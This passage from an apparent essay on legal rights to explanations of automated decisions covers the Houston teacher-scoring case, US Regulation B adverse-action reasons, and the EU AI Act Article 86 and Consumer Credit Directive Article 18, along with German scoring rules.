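The teachers' union sued. Its expert got limited access to the software but still couldn't recalculate the scores. The district also admitted that it wouldn't promptly correct an error in one teacher's score, because that would mean rerunning the analysis and could change everyone else's. In 2017 a federal judge found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right and allowed their due process claim to go to trial. The district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

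The Houston judge said that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secret alone, and he didn't order SAS to reveal anything. This remedy gives public bodies a reason to ask for a model they can explain before they buy one. Teachers also don't have to understand the statistics, because the district can't use the score unless it gives them a way to check it.

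Strikingly, the Houston teachers had a stronger claim to check their scores than a Wisconsin man facing prison had to check his. The cases differ partly because the Houston scores alone could get a teacher fired, whereas the Wisconsin judges treated COMPAS as one consideration among several. The Houston decision, a single trial judge's ruling before a settlement, also carries much less legal weight than the Wisconsin Supreme Court's.

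### The reasons that American lenders must give

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, a lender has to give a refused applicant specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. The reasons must be the principal ones and relate to factors the lender actually considered. The lender can't just say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

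The applicant gets the lender's reasons without suing or proving that a score was decisive, whether a person or a computer refused her. In these respects American borrowers are better off than CK was. But they receive little detail. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful, and a lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

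The commentary also lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons. One acceptable method compares the applicant's points on each factor with those of people who only just qualified. Another compares them with the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods disagree about her main reason:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just qualified | Average of all applicants |
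|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 32 |
| Payment history | 30 | 40 | 50 |

She is furthest behind on income by the first method (15 points against 10) and on payment history by the second (20 points against 12). The lender would list both if they were the only two factors, but with 20 factors and room for four, its choice of method can determine which ones she hears about. So methods can disagree under the rules for ordinary scorecards too, as LIME and SHAP do.

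In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said that lenders couldn't use the complexity of their algorithms as an excuse for not giving specific reasons. An agency can easily withdraw guidance like this, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation.

Federal policy has changed more on discrimination. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which means unintentionally harming one group more than others. In November 2025 the bureau proposed that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act shouldn't cover disparate impact. Lenders would still have to give reasons under the proposal, but some of those reasons would be less useful to applicants. If an applicant learned that her neighbourhood counted against her, and an adviser found that the lender's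 rule mostly excluded black applicants, they would have to show that the lender intended to treat people differently by race. A list of four factors is unlikely to establish that.

### New rights in Europe

The GDPR's protections apply mainly to fully automated decisions, so a lender could try to avoid them by having an employee approve each refusal. Two newer EU laws cover partly automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act applies to many kinds of decision, and Article 18 of the new Consumer Credit Directive applies to consumer loans but not mortgages.

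| | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The decision relies on a listed high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, hiring or public benefits, and significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful | The lender's assessment of a borrower involves automated processing of personal data |
| What she can ask for | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing |
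| What else she can do | Nothing further under this article | Give her own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision |
| Date of application | 2 August 2026 in the Act as adopted | 20 November 2026 |

Article 86 covers far more decisions but may require less. An employer could explain the role of its software by saying it ranked the candidates and a manager interviewed the top ten. That explanation might be clear and true without telling a rejected candidate why she came eleventh. Courts will have to decide whether the "main elements of the decision" include the reasons for the ranking. The article also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it may be useful mainly in cases the GDPR doesn't cover.

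The starting date of the right to an explanation in Article 86 is also open to argument. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for these high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest. Those duties are in a different chapter from Article 86, so postponing them doesn't in itself postpone the right. But that chapter also contains the rule for classifying a system as high-risk, and a company could argue that it has nothing to explain until the classification applies.

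The Consumer Credit Directive gave countries until 20 November 2025 to pass the necessary laws, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). The rules apply to lenders a year after that date. Germany missed the first deadline; a parliamentary committee was still reporting on the bill in April 2026.

A new German rule on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, also took effect on 20 November 2026. In its report *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) describes the rule as the country's first comprehensive legal basis for scoring and expects it to make the transparency requirements more specific.

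The woman on 900 euros a month would probably gain most from the directive. She could ask how the lender had assessed her, point out that she has a stable job, and have someone look at her application again, all without a lawyer. If the explanation mentioned two defaults she never had, she could say so in the same conversation. But the lender would be reviewing its own decision, and the directive doesn't oblige it to change it. If it refused her again, she would have to take the dispute to a regulator or a court, as CK did.
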